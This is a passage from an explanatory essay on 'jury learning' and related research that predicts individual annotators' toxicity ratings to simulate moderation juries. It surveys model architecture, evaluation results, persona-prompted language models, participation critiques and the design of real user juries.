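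The operator can choose jurors only by characteristics that the dataset records. Gordon and colleagues used ratings from a survey by Kumar and colleagues, which recorded annotators' characteristics, including gender, race, politics, age and how important religion was to them, but not which religion they followed. A moderator who suspected that "you people" meant Muslims could therefore ask for jurors who considered religion important, but not for Muslim jurors.

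Once the seats have their sheets, the software works through four steps.

1. It predicts the rating that every annotator in the dataset would give the comment, from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic").
2. It fills each seat with a random annotator who matches the sheet.
3. It averages the twelve predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has 100 juries, and takes the median of their averages as the verdict.

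If *r̂ⱼ* is the predicted rating of annotator *j* and *Jₜ* is the jury drawn on trial *t*, the verdict is

median over *t* = 1, …, 100 of (1/12) Σ *r̂ⱼ*, summing over the jurors *j* in *Jₜ*.

The comment counts as toxic if the verdict is above 1, the score for "slightly toxic." This threshold is lower than the survey's, which counted "moderately toxic" as a flag. Even so, two annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9 percent of the time about whether it exceeds the threshold.

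Statisticians call this a median-of-means estimate. If the model is badly wrong about a few annotators, the juries that include them may have odd averages, but a few odd averages barely move the median. The median helps much less when the model is wrong about most annotators. If the model misreads a phrase in African American English and overestimates everyone's rating, all 100 averages will be too high, and so will the median.

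The repeated draws also measure uncertainty, because the operator can see what share of the 100 juries would have called the comment toxic. The interface shows the range of verdicts and lets the operator open any jury to inspect its members, including their backgrounds, their past labels and the model's usual error in predicting them. If the dataset has too few people who match a sheet, the interface does not fill the seat and prompts the operator to collect more data.

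### Predicting a rating nobody gave

Gordon and colleagues compare the first step, which is the hardest, to the way Netflix predicts whether a customer will like a film. Netflix can usually draw on data from other customers who have already watched the film, but a moderation system has to judge a comment that was just posted and that no annotator has rated. Designers of recommender systems call this the cold-start problem, and in moderation it applies to every comment.

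The jury learning model combines three kinds of embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns as a description of something, so that similar things get similar lists.

The content embedding represents the comment's text and comes from BERTweet, a language model pretrained on English tweets. Nobody has rated the new comment, so the model has to predict how people would react to it from its resemblance to comments they have rated. Without the content embedding, the model could still learn that some annotators are stricter than others, but it would predict that each annotator gives a death threat and a thank-you note the same rating.

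The annotator embedding describes one person. If the model had only group data, two liberal Black women of the same age and education would get identical predictions on every comment. Gordon and colleagues modeled individuals largely to avoid the ecological fallacy, the assumption that a person holds the average view of their group.

The group embeddings describe characteristics such as race or political affiliation. The model uses them because most annotators rated only about 20 comments, which may include nothing like the new one. A group embedding draws on the ratings of everyone who shares a characteristic, which provides a reasonable first guess at how a person would rate the comment. The annotator embedding then adjusts that guess for how the person differs from the group.

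The software joins the three kinds of embedding into one long list, *x*₀, and passes it to a Deep & Cross Network, a design from large recommender systems. The network is needed because adding up separate effects would be too crude. A model that added a comment's severity to an annotator's strictness would treat a strict annotator as equally strict about swearing and about blasphemy. The "cross" part of the network multiplies features together instead. In the standard version of the design, each layer computes

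*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*₀ ⊙ (*W*ₗ*x*ₗ + *b*ₗ) + *x*ₗ,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the software learns *W*ₗ and *b*ₗ during training. Suppose one number in the list is high for comments about religion and another is high for devout annotators. Their product is high only when a devout annotator meets a comment about religion, so the model can raise its prediction in that case alone. Gordon and colleagues used three cross layers. The "deep" part is an ordinary neural network that picks up less regular combinations, and a final layer turns everything into one predicted rating.

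They first tuned BERTweet on a large set of comments from Jigsaw, then trained the whole model for two passes through the survey ratings. After that they froze BERTweet, which tends to start memorizing its training data after a few passes, and trained the newer parts for eight more. Training on the survey minimized the squared difference between each person's actual and predicted ratings. When only one of five annotators objected to a comment, that objection stayed in the data as an example of what that annotator objects to.

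The system dates from 2022, and its language model, BERTweet, is much smaller than the models that platforms now use for moderation. BERTweet received at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a comment and none of the surrounding thread. But the same procedure for choosing and sampling jurors would work with any model that can predict a particular person's rating.

### Changing the jury

An operator can make a jury conditional, so that some seats depend on what the comment is about. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm." They suggest software that sorts text by topic could replace the keywords. They also imagine the owner of a news-sharing site letting four seats vary with the section where a comment appears.

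Conditional juries are a direct way to give more say to people with more at stake. But someone has to write the conditions, and a condition can fail without anyone noticing. The comment "You people ruin every thread you touch" contains no hashtag and names no group, so a keyword rule would send it to the default jury. A rule based on the thread's topic would do better, because it could at least detect that the conversation was about a mosque.

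An operator can also check how much a verdict depended on who was on the jury by looking for a counterfactual jury, which makes the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the verdict. Suppose the operator has given nine seats to group A and three to group B, and the model predicts that members of A would rate a comment 0.7 on average and members of B would rate it 1.5.

| Seats for A | Seats for B | Mean rating | Verdict |
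|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | (9 × 0.7 + 3 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.90 | Not toxic |
| 8 | 4 | (8 × 0.7 + 4 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.97 | Not toxic |
| 7 | 5 | (7 × 0.7 + 5 × 1.5) / 12 = 1.03 | Toxic |

Changing one seat isn't enough to reverse the verdict, but changing two is. With many groups there are too many combinations to check by hand, so Gordon and colleagues state the search as an optimization problem. Let *pₖ* be the number of seats that group *k* has now, *pₖ*\* the number it would have on the new jury, and *sₖ* its predicted rating. To turn a "not toxic" verdict into a "toxic" one, the software looks for the whole numbers *pₖ*\* that

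minimize Σ (*pₖ* − *pₖ*\*)²

subject to Σ *pₖ*\* = 12, (1/12) Σ *pₖ*\**sₖ* > 1 and *pₖ*\* ≥ 0.

In the example, moving one seat gives a sum of squares of 1² + 1² = 2 but leaves the mean at 0.97, which doesn't meet the second condition. Moving two seats gives 2² + 2² = 8 and meets it. When there are more groups, the change with the smallest sum is not always the one that replaces the fewest jurors. Moving three seats gives a sum of only 6 if the seats leave three different groups and go to three others, so the software would rank that change ahead of moving two seats from A to B.

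The verdict in this example also depends on averaging. On the jury that finds the comment toxic, seven of the twelve jurors have predicted ratings below 1, but the other five have ratings high enough to make the average toxic. If the jury decided by majority vote, which is how jury learning combines yes-or-no labels, B would need seven seats, and the operator would have to change four. Averaging gives more influence to a minority with strong feelings, which may be what an operator wants when a comment targets that minority, but it also gives more influence to any group that rates everything harshly.

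Members of a real group differ in their views, so the 100 sampled juries would not all agree. Suppose predicted ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7. The average of twelve jurors then has a standard deviation of about 0.2. With eight seats for A and four for B, about 43 percent of juries would find the comment toxic. With seven and five, about 57 percent would. Moving one seat flips the official verdict, although the underlying opinion changes only modestly. In roughly one run out of ten, the random draw of jurors would also put the median of the 100 juries on the other side of the threshold of 1. For a comment this close to the threshold, the share of juries that find it toxic is more informative than the verdict.

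### How close the predictions come

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments left out of its training data. They measured its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings. They compared the model with a BERTweet classifier trained in the usual way on combined labels, which makes the same prediction for everyone.

The standard classifier was off by 0.90 points on the five-level scale, and jury learning was off by 0.61. To find the source of the gain, the researchers also trained a version without annotator embeddings, using only the text and each person's group memberships. Its error was 0.81, so demographic data removed 0.09 points of error and data about the individual removed another 0.20. This fits the earlier finding that personal thresholds improved Perspective far more than demographic ones did. The researchers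 did not report a version with annotator embeddings but no group data, which would have shown whether demographics add anything once the model has a person's own ratings.

The improvement was largest for the people whom the standard classifier predicted worst.

| Annotators | Standard classifier (MAE) | Jury learning (MAE) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
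| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The standard classifier's error was 35 percent higher for Black annotators than for Asian ones, and jury learning cut that gap to about 5 percent. The method risked erasing the views of small groups, because a model that uses information from similar people can rely on it too heavily. The operator would still have the impression that the group was represented on the jury. These results suggest that this did not happen to the larger racial groups. They are weaker evidence about narrow combinations of traits, of which the researchers tested only two, one of them a group of 54 conservative Hispanic men.

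To test whole juries, the researchers wanted comments rated by at least twelve people. The dataset had none, so they used comments rated by ten, treating each set of ten annotators as a jury and comparing the average of their actual ratings with the average of the model's predictions for them. Across 550 such juries, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

Jury-level errors are smaller than individual ones because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If the individual errors were independent, averaging ten of them would reduce an error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The actual jury-level error is 0.27, so some of the error is probably shared, as happens when the model misjudges the comment itself. Drawing more juries can't remove this shared error.

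The test also differs from the system's intended use. The model was given the identities of the ten people on each jury, and Gordon and colleagues attribute its advantage to this, since each person strongly affects an average of only ten ratings. In normal use, the operator specifies characteristics and the software draws 100 random juries, so the quirks of individual jurors mostly average out. The verdict is then close to an average of the groups' mean predictions, weighted by each group's number of seats. In principle, the version of the model with only group data could produce similar verdicts. The researchers did not compare the two versions under this procedure, nor did they check the full procedure's verdicts against those of real people chosen to match the same twelve sheets.

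Later results for the architecture are mixed. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) rebuilt jury learning with a newer text model and compared it with several other methods, including their own, on five datasets. It was often among the second-best, but it did much worse on the toxicity ratings for which Gordon and colleagues had built it. In this test, only 40 percent of the annotators appeared in both the training and test data. The model has no learned embedding for an annotator who is missing from the training data, so it loses the information that contributed most to accuracy in 2022. But the other methods were tested on the same annotators, and the one Xu and colleagues designed did best. When they averaged the predictions for each comment before scoring them, the leading methods performed about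 equally well on toxicity.

A forum that wants to seat its own members would need each of them to label some comments first, and the 2022 results don't show how many comments would be enough. An operator who picks jurors from the original dataset wouldn't have this problem, since the model has already trained on labels from all of them.

### What sixteen moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues studied what kind of jury people would pick, and whether their choices would make any difference, with 18 volunteer moderators, nearly all of them from Discord. The study was an online survey about an invented platform, although the abstract calls it a field evaluation. Each moderator received an explanation of a standard classifier and of jury learning, read a sample of comments, and filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analyzed 16 juries. They left out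 two moderators who had used the option "Other" to mean "anyone," because the software would have searched for annotators who had described themselves as "other."

"Jury Learning" compares the moderators' juries with the implicit jury, its term for the average makeup of the annotators behind the existing labels, which was 74 percent White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors, or about nine of the twelve seats, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. The shares of liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly, so the moderators do not seem to have used the seats to favor a political side.

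The figure of 31.5 is so high partly because a jury has only twelve seats. One seat is 8.3 percent of the jury, so giving a single seat to a group that makes up 0.5 percent of annotators multiplies its representation by about 17. An operator can't give the group less without leaving it out. The form may also have had an effect. It offered seven options for race, and the average jury used 5.7 of them. People who see a list of groups beside twelve empty seats may feel they should include nearly every group.

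When explaining their choice of jury, 13 of the 16 moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and 10 said they had prioritized the groups that the sample comments attacked. Six expected their jury to find more comments toxic.

After the survey, the researchers ran the 16 juries through the model. On average, 13.6 percent of a jury's verdicts differed from those of the standard classifier, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points across juries. Gordon told Stanford HAI that this was "a lot of different decisions" and that those on edge cases could matter greatly to a forum.

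Verdicts flipped more often on divisive comments. Two random annotators disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about comments whose verdict flipped and 37.2 percent of the time about the rest, which correspond roughly to vote splits of 63–37 and 75–25. Any change of model or jury would probably produce some of this pattern, because a divisive comment is likely to have an average rating near the threshold, where a small shift is enough to flip the verdict.

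The 14 percent may not be due entirely to the more diverse juries, because the comparison changed both the makeup of the group and the model. The moderators' verdicts came from the jury learning model, and the baseline verdicts came from a different one. Even a jury with exactly the same makeup as the dataset would probably have flipped some verdicts. The researchers did not report how that jury would have voted, so the share of the 14 percent due to the moderators' choices is unknown.

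The study doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, either. They were closer to the opinions of the kinds of people the moderators had chosen, since the model's error for those jurors was 0.62, against 1.05 for the standard classifier. But the moderators did not review the changed verdicts, and nobody asked any forum's members whether they preferred them. The paper also doesn't report how many comments changed from "not toxic" to "toxic" and how many changed the other way, so it is unclear whether the juries would have led to more removals. Checking the verdicts against majority labels would not help much. In VentureBeat's *Stanford researchers propose jury learning as a way to mitigate bias*, Gordon said that when he and a colleague simulated re-collecting a popular toxicity dataset with different annotators, about 40 percent of the labels flipped.

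No live community used the system either. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper about the gap between what algorithms predict and what their designers care about, notes that the study did not examine moderation decisions or toxicity ratings at the time of deployment. The survey asked moderators how legitimate they found jury learning compared with a standard algorithm. Gordon and colleagues put the answers in their supplementary materials, along with a repeat of the study with ordinary platform users, but the main paper draws no conclusion about legitimacy from either.

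### Who picks the jury

*Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, a doctoral dissertation (Gordon, 2023), presents jury learning together with disagreement deconvolution, which corrects scores that overstate how well a classifier does when people disagree. Jury learning does not remove the disagreement that makes toxicity hard to classify. The classifier still has to keep or remove each comment, so it will contradict everyone who would have decided the other way. Its advantage is that the operator can see who those people are likely to be and decide whether overruling them is acceptable.

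This gives the operator a great deal of power. In an American court, lawyers for both sides question potential jurors and can object to them, but in jury learning one person can choose all twelve jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who selects racist jurors, on purpose or by accident, will get a racist classifier. But they argue that the people who happened to label a classifier's data are already a jury of sorts, and that an explicit choice of jurors is easier to criticize than an accidental one.

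That reply is convincing only if other people can see the choice. The researchers therefore want organizations to publish the makeup of their juries and let anyone try alternatives in a public version of the interface. They compare this to a *Batson* challenge, in which a party to an American trial objects that the other side has excluded a juror on forbidden grounds. The public interface seems more useful than the published makeup. Someone whose comment was removed would learn very little from a list of twelve seats, but could learn from a counterfactual jury that the removal depended on two of them. Even then, they could only complain, and the operator would still decide whether to change the seats. In the researchers' scenario, the owner of the news-sharing site invites members to test juries and agree on one together, but the software doesn't require this.

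Gordon and colleagues also worry that a platform could use a jury to avoid responsibility. It could decline to take a position on a hard question and blame the jury for the result, even though the platform decided who was on the jury, which comments it would judge and how much its verdict would count. The jury metaphor makes this easier, because a user who hears that "a jury" removed a comment will probably imagine people reading it and arguing about it. Real jurors deliberate and sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument or learn what a phrase means, but predicted jurors have no opportunity to do so.

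Jury learning also puts annotators' privacy at risk. An operator can seat LGBTQ+ jurors only if the dataset records which annotators are LGBTQ+, and the interface displays each juror's background beside their past labels. Someone could match those details with other records and identify the person. Gordon and colleagues recommend telling annotators about this risk and exploring differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit what a model's outputs can reveal about any one individual. Consent is also a problem, because someone who agrees to rate 20 comments for a small payment has not clearly agreed to have their predicted opinions applied to strangers' posts for years afterward.

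Predictions of individual judgments can also help people make decisions themselves. Moderators of the same forum often disagree, but one of them usually decides each case alone. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for Reddit that predicts how each member of a moderation team would rule on a case and recommends a vote by a panel of several moderators when it predicts a split. In a simulation on a large toxicity dataset, sending a third of the cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, in which crowd workers applied a real rule from the forum r/ChangeMyView, a similar result required sending 60 percent. If the tool misses a disagreement, one moderator decides the case as usual, whereas an error in jury learning's predictions directly affects the verdict.

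## Can predicted jurors stand in for real people?

There are two reasons to doubt that predicted jurors can replace real ones. The predictions may be wrong, especially for people unlike most of those in the data. Even a correct prediction also gives a juror no chance to learn something, object or change their mind. Experiments can measure how often predictions are wrong, but whether a correct prediction would be enough depends on what a jury is for.

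### Learning one person's habits

Before jury learning, Davani and colleagues built a simpler model of individual annotators. One language model turns each comment into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each annotator uses that list to predict the annotator's answer. During training, the model's error on a comment is the sum of its errors for the annotators who labeled it. On seven yes-or-no tasks, taking the majority of the predicted answers matched or beat a model trained on majority labels. But each layer needs many labels from its annotator. In the team's hate speech dataset, 18 annotators had labeled about 4,800 posts each on average, whereas most people in the toxicity survey used for jury learning rated about 20.

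*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) presents a system that doesn't rely on an operator to choose the jury, since an operator may not recognize whom a comment targets or may pick jurors with similar views. The system predicts which group a comment targets and then how annotators from that group would rate it. On 100 comments that the researchers labeled by hand, it identified exactly the right groups 58 percent of the time. It uses only the comment's text, so it would have almost no information for identifying the target of "You people ruin every thread you touch."

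Fleisig and colleagues gave the system a description of each annotator in ordinary sentences. They varied that description and measured the average error on the same survey ratings that jury learning used.

| What the model knows about the annotator | Error (MAE) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| ID number | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Online habits, experiences and opinions | 0.79 |
| Demographics, habits, experiences and opinions | 0.69 |
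| All of the above plus ID number | 0.74 |

Demographics seem to matter here and identity does not, the reverse of the jury learning result. But the fullest descriptions nearly identify individuals, since more than 91 percent of the distinct sets of answers belonged to a single annotator. The researchers also divided the data by comment, so one person's ratings could appear in both the training and the test data. The model could have learned how one 60-year-old parent rates comments without learning anything about 60-year-old parents in general. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that the ID numbers failed because their language model makes better use of words than of arbitrary codes.

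Larger language models can pick up a person's habits from a few examples in the prompt. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Learning with Disagreements competition, where one task was to predict individual annotators' answers. The two leading teams gave a language model some of a person's past answers and had it predict the next one. The winners first trained their model further on the competition's data, then gave it as many examples as they could. The runners-up used ten per person (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*).

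On sarcasm, the winning system missed people's ratings by about 0.8 points on a six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for always guessing the most common rating. On irony, it was wrong 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. The winners found that using people's past answers greatly improved predictions and that demographic data had a negligible effect, although nationality and ethnicity helped another team's smaller model.

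The competition had no toxicity data, and every annotator in the test set also appeared in the training data. But if ten examples worked as well for toxicity, a forum could use its own members as predicted jurors after each spent a few minutes rating examples.

### Testing whether the group helps

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic data improve predictions for people whose ratings the model already has, which the jury learning paper did not test. Using 111,780 ratings by 5,002 annotators from the toxicity survey, the researchers trained three versions of Davani's model. The first had only a separate layer for each annotator. The second added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. The third had the same layers as the second, but the researchers shuffled annotators among the groups at random. If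 knowing that an annotator is a woman improves predictions, the version with real groups should be more accurate than the one with shuffled groups.

| Annotators | No groups (F1) | Real groups (F1) | Shuffled groups (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither were those for age, education or sexual orientation. The sample included only 23 non-binary people, and their scores varied by six or seven points between runs, so the experiment could have missed a real effect for them. It also tested one characteristic at a time, so it would miss any effect specific to a combination of them, such as being a young Black woman.

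The follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), used combinations of characteristics and a larger language model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained it on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, including rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. With each text, they gave the model the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, both, or neither.

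When the test paired new texts with annotators from the training data, the demographic description improved predictions somewhat and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the description to the ID made no substantial difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, the description and the ID each gave at most a negligible gain over the text alone.

The researchers investigated why descriptions had helped with familiar annotators by comparing people whose combination of traits was unique with people who shared a common combination. The descriptions helped mainly with people whose combination was unique. The model had apparently used the descriptions to identify individual annotators, which may also have happened in the experiment by Fleisig and colleagues.

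### Why the group reveals so little

These results are consistent with the survey finding that groups differ on average. In the earlier example, 20 percent of straight readers and 29 percent of LGBTQ+ readers would flag a comment. For a model predicting each reader's answer, the most accurate prediction is "no flag" for everyone in both groups, so knowing a reader's group doesn't change any prediction. With equal numbers in each group, group membership explains only about 1 percent of the variance in the answers.

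Now suppose that 28 percent of the LGBTQ+ readers flag comments like this nine times in ten, while the rest flag them one time in twenty. The overall rate is still 29 percent. A model that uses only group membership predicts "no flag" for every reader and is right 71 percent of the time. A model that uses past ratings to identify the strict readers is right 94 percent of the time.

Some differences between such readers may not come from lasting traits. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for annotator characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in each of three splits of its data. The only two it found were how much the person minded seeing that particular comment and how strongly they thought it should be removed. A platform can't know either without showing the person the comment.

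This limits how much an operator can change the outcome by specifying a jury by group, because jury learning's 100 random draws leave little except the difference between group averages. If the operator in the example replaced twelve straight jurors with twelve LGBTQ+ jurors, the expected number of votes to flag the comment would rise only from 2.4 to about 3.5. The choice of groups would still matter for comments that divide them sharply, such as the "Jus' sayin'" comment in the study by Goyal and colleagues, but it would matter very little for many others.

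An operator could instead choose jurors by how they rate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how far they agree with one another, which is closer to what the models can predict. But choosing jurors for their opinions comes close to choosing the verdict. Reserving a seat for LGBTQ+ jurors on a case about an LGBTQ+ person at least has a justification that doesn't depend on how those jurors will vote.

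### Asking a language model to play the part

A platform would not need annotators if a language model could answer as "a Black woman" or "a religious parent" would. Researchers call such a description a persona. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested personas on the toxicity survey with five small open models, using every combination of eight traits. It measured agreement with the real annotators by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

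Four of the five models did best with a persona of one to three traits. Mistral-7B's score, for example, rose from 0.276 with no persona to 0.323 when given the annotator's LGBTQ+ status and politics. No model imitated annotators best when given all eight traits. Even these modest gains are probably overstated, because eight traits allow 255 combinations and the figures are each model's best.

Personas also improve predictions for some groups more than others. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) had eight open models judge posts as members of eight groups defined by race and gender. Naming the group usually improved accuracy, but it had little effect for Native American men and made predictions worse for Hispanic women. Models given a persona rated posts inoffensive more often, whereas Hispanic women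 themselves had rated 65 percent of posts offensive, the highest share of any group.

A summary of a group's values, which another model wrote from 14 example ratings, generally worked better than the group's name, though not for Hispanic women.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. It found that the models misrepresented groups and made their members seem too alike. This would be particularly damaging in a jury. Twelve simulated jurors who all closely resemble a group's typical member would agree with one another, so the software would report near-unanimity on a comment that divides the real group.

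Flattening matters less if the goal is only to estimate a group's average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked language models what percentage of men, women or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They used 120 comments that at least 50 members of the relevant group had rated. For women, a single answer from a model came about as close to the group's figure as the average of three to five women's ratings.

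The comparison works because a few real ratings are a noisy guide to a large group. If a share *f* of the group would call a comment toxic, the average of *k* members' yes-or-no ratings has an expected squared error of

*f*(1 − *f*) / *k*.

A model's expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. The variance is small because the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so asking it again does little to reduce the error. If 40 percent of women would call a comment toxic, an estimate from three women's ratings is typically off by 28 percentage points, and one from twelve by 14. A model as accurate as three to five women is useful to a developer who can afford only a few raters, but twelve women would give a better estimate.

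Newer and larger models don't reliably do better. Amin and colleagues found that size generally helped, but some medium-sized models beat larger ones from other companies. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, because the model shifted from estimating what people think toward applying a definition of toxicity. Atil and colleagues found that, without personas, reasoning versions did better than the originals for small models but worse for large ones. All these models are older than the strongest ones now available, so the exact error rates may be out of date.

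### Whom the predictions miss

Predictions tend to be worst for people who disagree most with others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets. The methods learned from people's past ratings, and none used demographics or a language model prompted to play the annotator. For each standard deviation increase in how much someone disagreed with others, the squared error rose by about 2.5 percent of the squared range of the scale. On the five-level toxicity scale, that would raise a typical error from 0.9 points to 1.1.

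Surprisingly, people who had supplied more ratings were not significantly easier to predict. Some of the hard-to-predict annotators were probably careless, since careless raters also disagree with everyone, and the study can't distinguish them from people with consistent but unpopular views. But if the pattern holds for consistent dissenters, it is a serious problem for predicted juries, whose main purpose is to make sure dissenters are heard.

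Small and intersecting groups are also hard to predict. When Amin and colleagues had a model estimate the views of increasingly specific groups, such as college-educated people and then college-educated Black women, its error rose steadily. The error was also generally higher for less common racial groups. In one test, human estimators did better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Fleisig and colleagues reported an average error above 1.24 for transgender annotators but below 0.66 for non-binary ones. A gap that large between two small groups may be due more to sample size than to anything about either group.

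A platform that predicts one group badly could improve by recruiting more people from that group, but it could not do this for every combination of traits. Eight traits with two values each define 256 groups, so the survey's 17,280 participants would average about 68 per group. With four values per trait there would be 65,536 groups, nearly four times the number of participants.

### What a correct prediction leaves out

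To predict how jurors would rate a comment after reading its thread, a model would have to learn from ratings made that way. The annotators in the toxicity survey saw comments without their threads, so a model could predict their ratings perfectly and still miss what a juror would learn from the conversation. For example, a juror who opened the thread might see that the person addressed had just mentioned going to mosque, and realize what "you people" meant.

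A real juror can also refuse the question. She might say that the comment is hostile but the rule is bad, or that the platform should be asking why the stranger gets such replies every week. A model trained to output a rating from 0 to 4 cannot express either view. Its predictions also won't reflect a change in her opinion unless someone asks her again.

Writers on participation in AI design have warned for years against calling this kind of work participation. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and use the term "participation-washing" for projects that claim to be participatory without sharing power. Under these distinctions, the people whose judgments jury learning predicts took part as paid workers, and calling them jurors afterward did not give them a say in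 any forum's decisions. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues reviewed proposals to replace human research participants with language models. They found that the proposals aimed to lower costs and make data more diverse but conflicted with the reasons for including people, such as representation and understanding.

Researchers who build these models make similar concessions. Fleisig and colleagues want predictions to help recruit more diverse participants, not replace that recruitment. Amin and colleagues accept that direct participation may matter more than statistical accuracy in high-stakes cases.

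The objection is convincing against a platform that tells users "a jury of your peers" removed their comment. It is weaker against a platform that uses the same software only as a better classifier. An ordinary toxicity model doesn't let anyone learn, object or reconsider either, so replacing it with a predicted jury doesn't reduce participation. The danger is that the platform will then see no need to convene a jury of real people.

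Defenders of prediction can also point to the number of posts. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Having twelve people spend 30 seconds on each would take 50 million hours a day, the work of more than six million full-time jurors. No platform will do this, so for most posts the realistic alternative to a predicted jury is other software.

But a platform doesn't need a jury for every post. By the same calculation, sending one request in 10,000 to real jurors would take 5,000 hours a day, or about 625 full-time jurors. Predictions could help choose those cases. Fleisig and colleagues suggest flagging comments on which the targeted group is likely to disagree with the majority, and passing some decisions to members of the community.

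Such a system depends on the model detecting controversial comments, which it does worst when opinion is most divided. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, found that posts provoking opposed reactions were harder to predict and that models often underestimated the opposition. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that a model with a separate output for each annotator was 28 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones, a wider gap than the 22 points for an ordinary classifier. A platform that sends people only the cases its model marks as uncertain would miss the disputes that the model wrongly classifies as agreement, so it would also need to give real jurors a random sample of the cases the model classifies as easy.

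## How do juries of real users decide moderation cases?

Real jurors, unlike predicted ones, can read the thread to see whom a comment means by "you people". Companies have given moderation cases to juries of users since at least 2011. An influential plan for such juries began as Jenny Fan's student project at Harvard. In Harvard MDE's *Doing social media justice*, Fan said that existing moderation methods were doing little to build public trust. Fan and Zhang (2020) developed the idea in *Digital Juries*, which divides a jury's work into five stages: jury selection, onboarding, case trial, consensus formation and outcome enforcement.

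### From choosing jurors to enforcing a verdict

A platform that uses juries decides who may serve and who hears which case. Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, opened its juries in 2012 to adults with verified identities. Applicants also needed, among other things, an account more than 180 days old, over 100 posts and over 50 followers (Zhao and Hu, 2025, *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*). Conditions like these keep out throwaway accounts, but they also exclude newcomers and people who mostly read.

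Assigning jurors to cases at random makes it hard to pack a jury. If an organized group makes up a tenth of the pool, it will get four or more of six seats in only about one case in 800. But random assignment can leave out the people who understand a comment best. If a tenth of the pool would recognize "you people" as a jab at Muslims, a jury of six has a 47 percent chance of including at least one of them. A jury of twelve raises that chance to 72 percent but takes twice as much of people's time.

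Jurors learn the rule, the possible penalties and how to use the software during onboarding. Practice cases with official answers would probably make verdicts more uniform, but they would also train jurors to think like the company's reviewers. Someone who will hear only one case is unlikely to sit through half an hour of training. A standing juror might, but after hundreds of cases that juror is no longer much like an ordinary user.

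At the case trial, jurors see the thread, and a statement from each side might also help. Profiles and past posts could show whether two people are friends who insult each other for fun, but they could also turn jurors against someone for reasons unrelated to the comment. They also expose more private information to strangers. Any extra material takes jurors more time to read.

Consensus formation turns the jurors' opinions into a verdict. If jurors vote privately, they don't have to be online together and a confident speaker can't sway them, but a juror who knows what a phrase means can't explain it to the others. The platform must also choose how much agreement to require. Suppose each of six jurors independently has an 80 percent chance of favoring removal. At least four will favor it in 90 percent of cases, but all six will in only 26 percent. If verdicts had to be unanimous, jurors would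 therefore need to persuade each other in about three cases out of four. With a majority rule, the platform would need a way to break ties, since 8 percent of these votes would split three to three.

The final stage, outcome enforcement, determines what effect a verdict has. The jury might choose the penalty or only decide whether the comment broke the rule, and the company might have to follow the verdict or only consider it. Binding verdicts give users real power, but the company must carry out even the mistaken ones. The company can correct mistakes if verdicts are advisory, but it can also ignore any verdict it finds inconvenient.

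### Blind votes and conversations

Fan and Zhang tested two kinds of jury with 82 participants in groups of six. In the "scalable" version, jurors rated how toxic the content was and recommended an action in a single round of blind voting. In the "immersive" version, they first talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes, with no upper limit, and could change their votes. The researchers compared both versions with a "status quo" condition, in which participants saw the platform's decision and its reasons but had no say.

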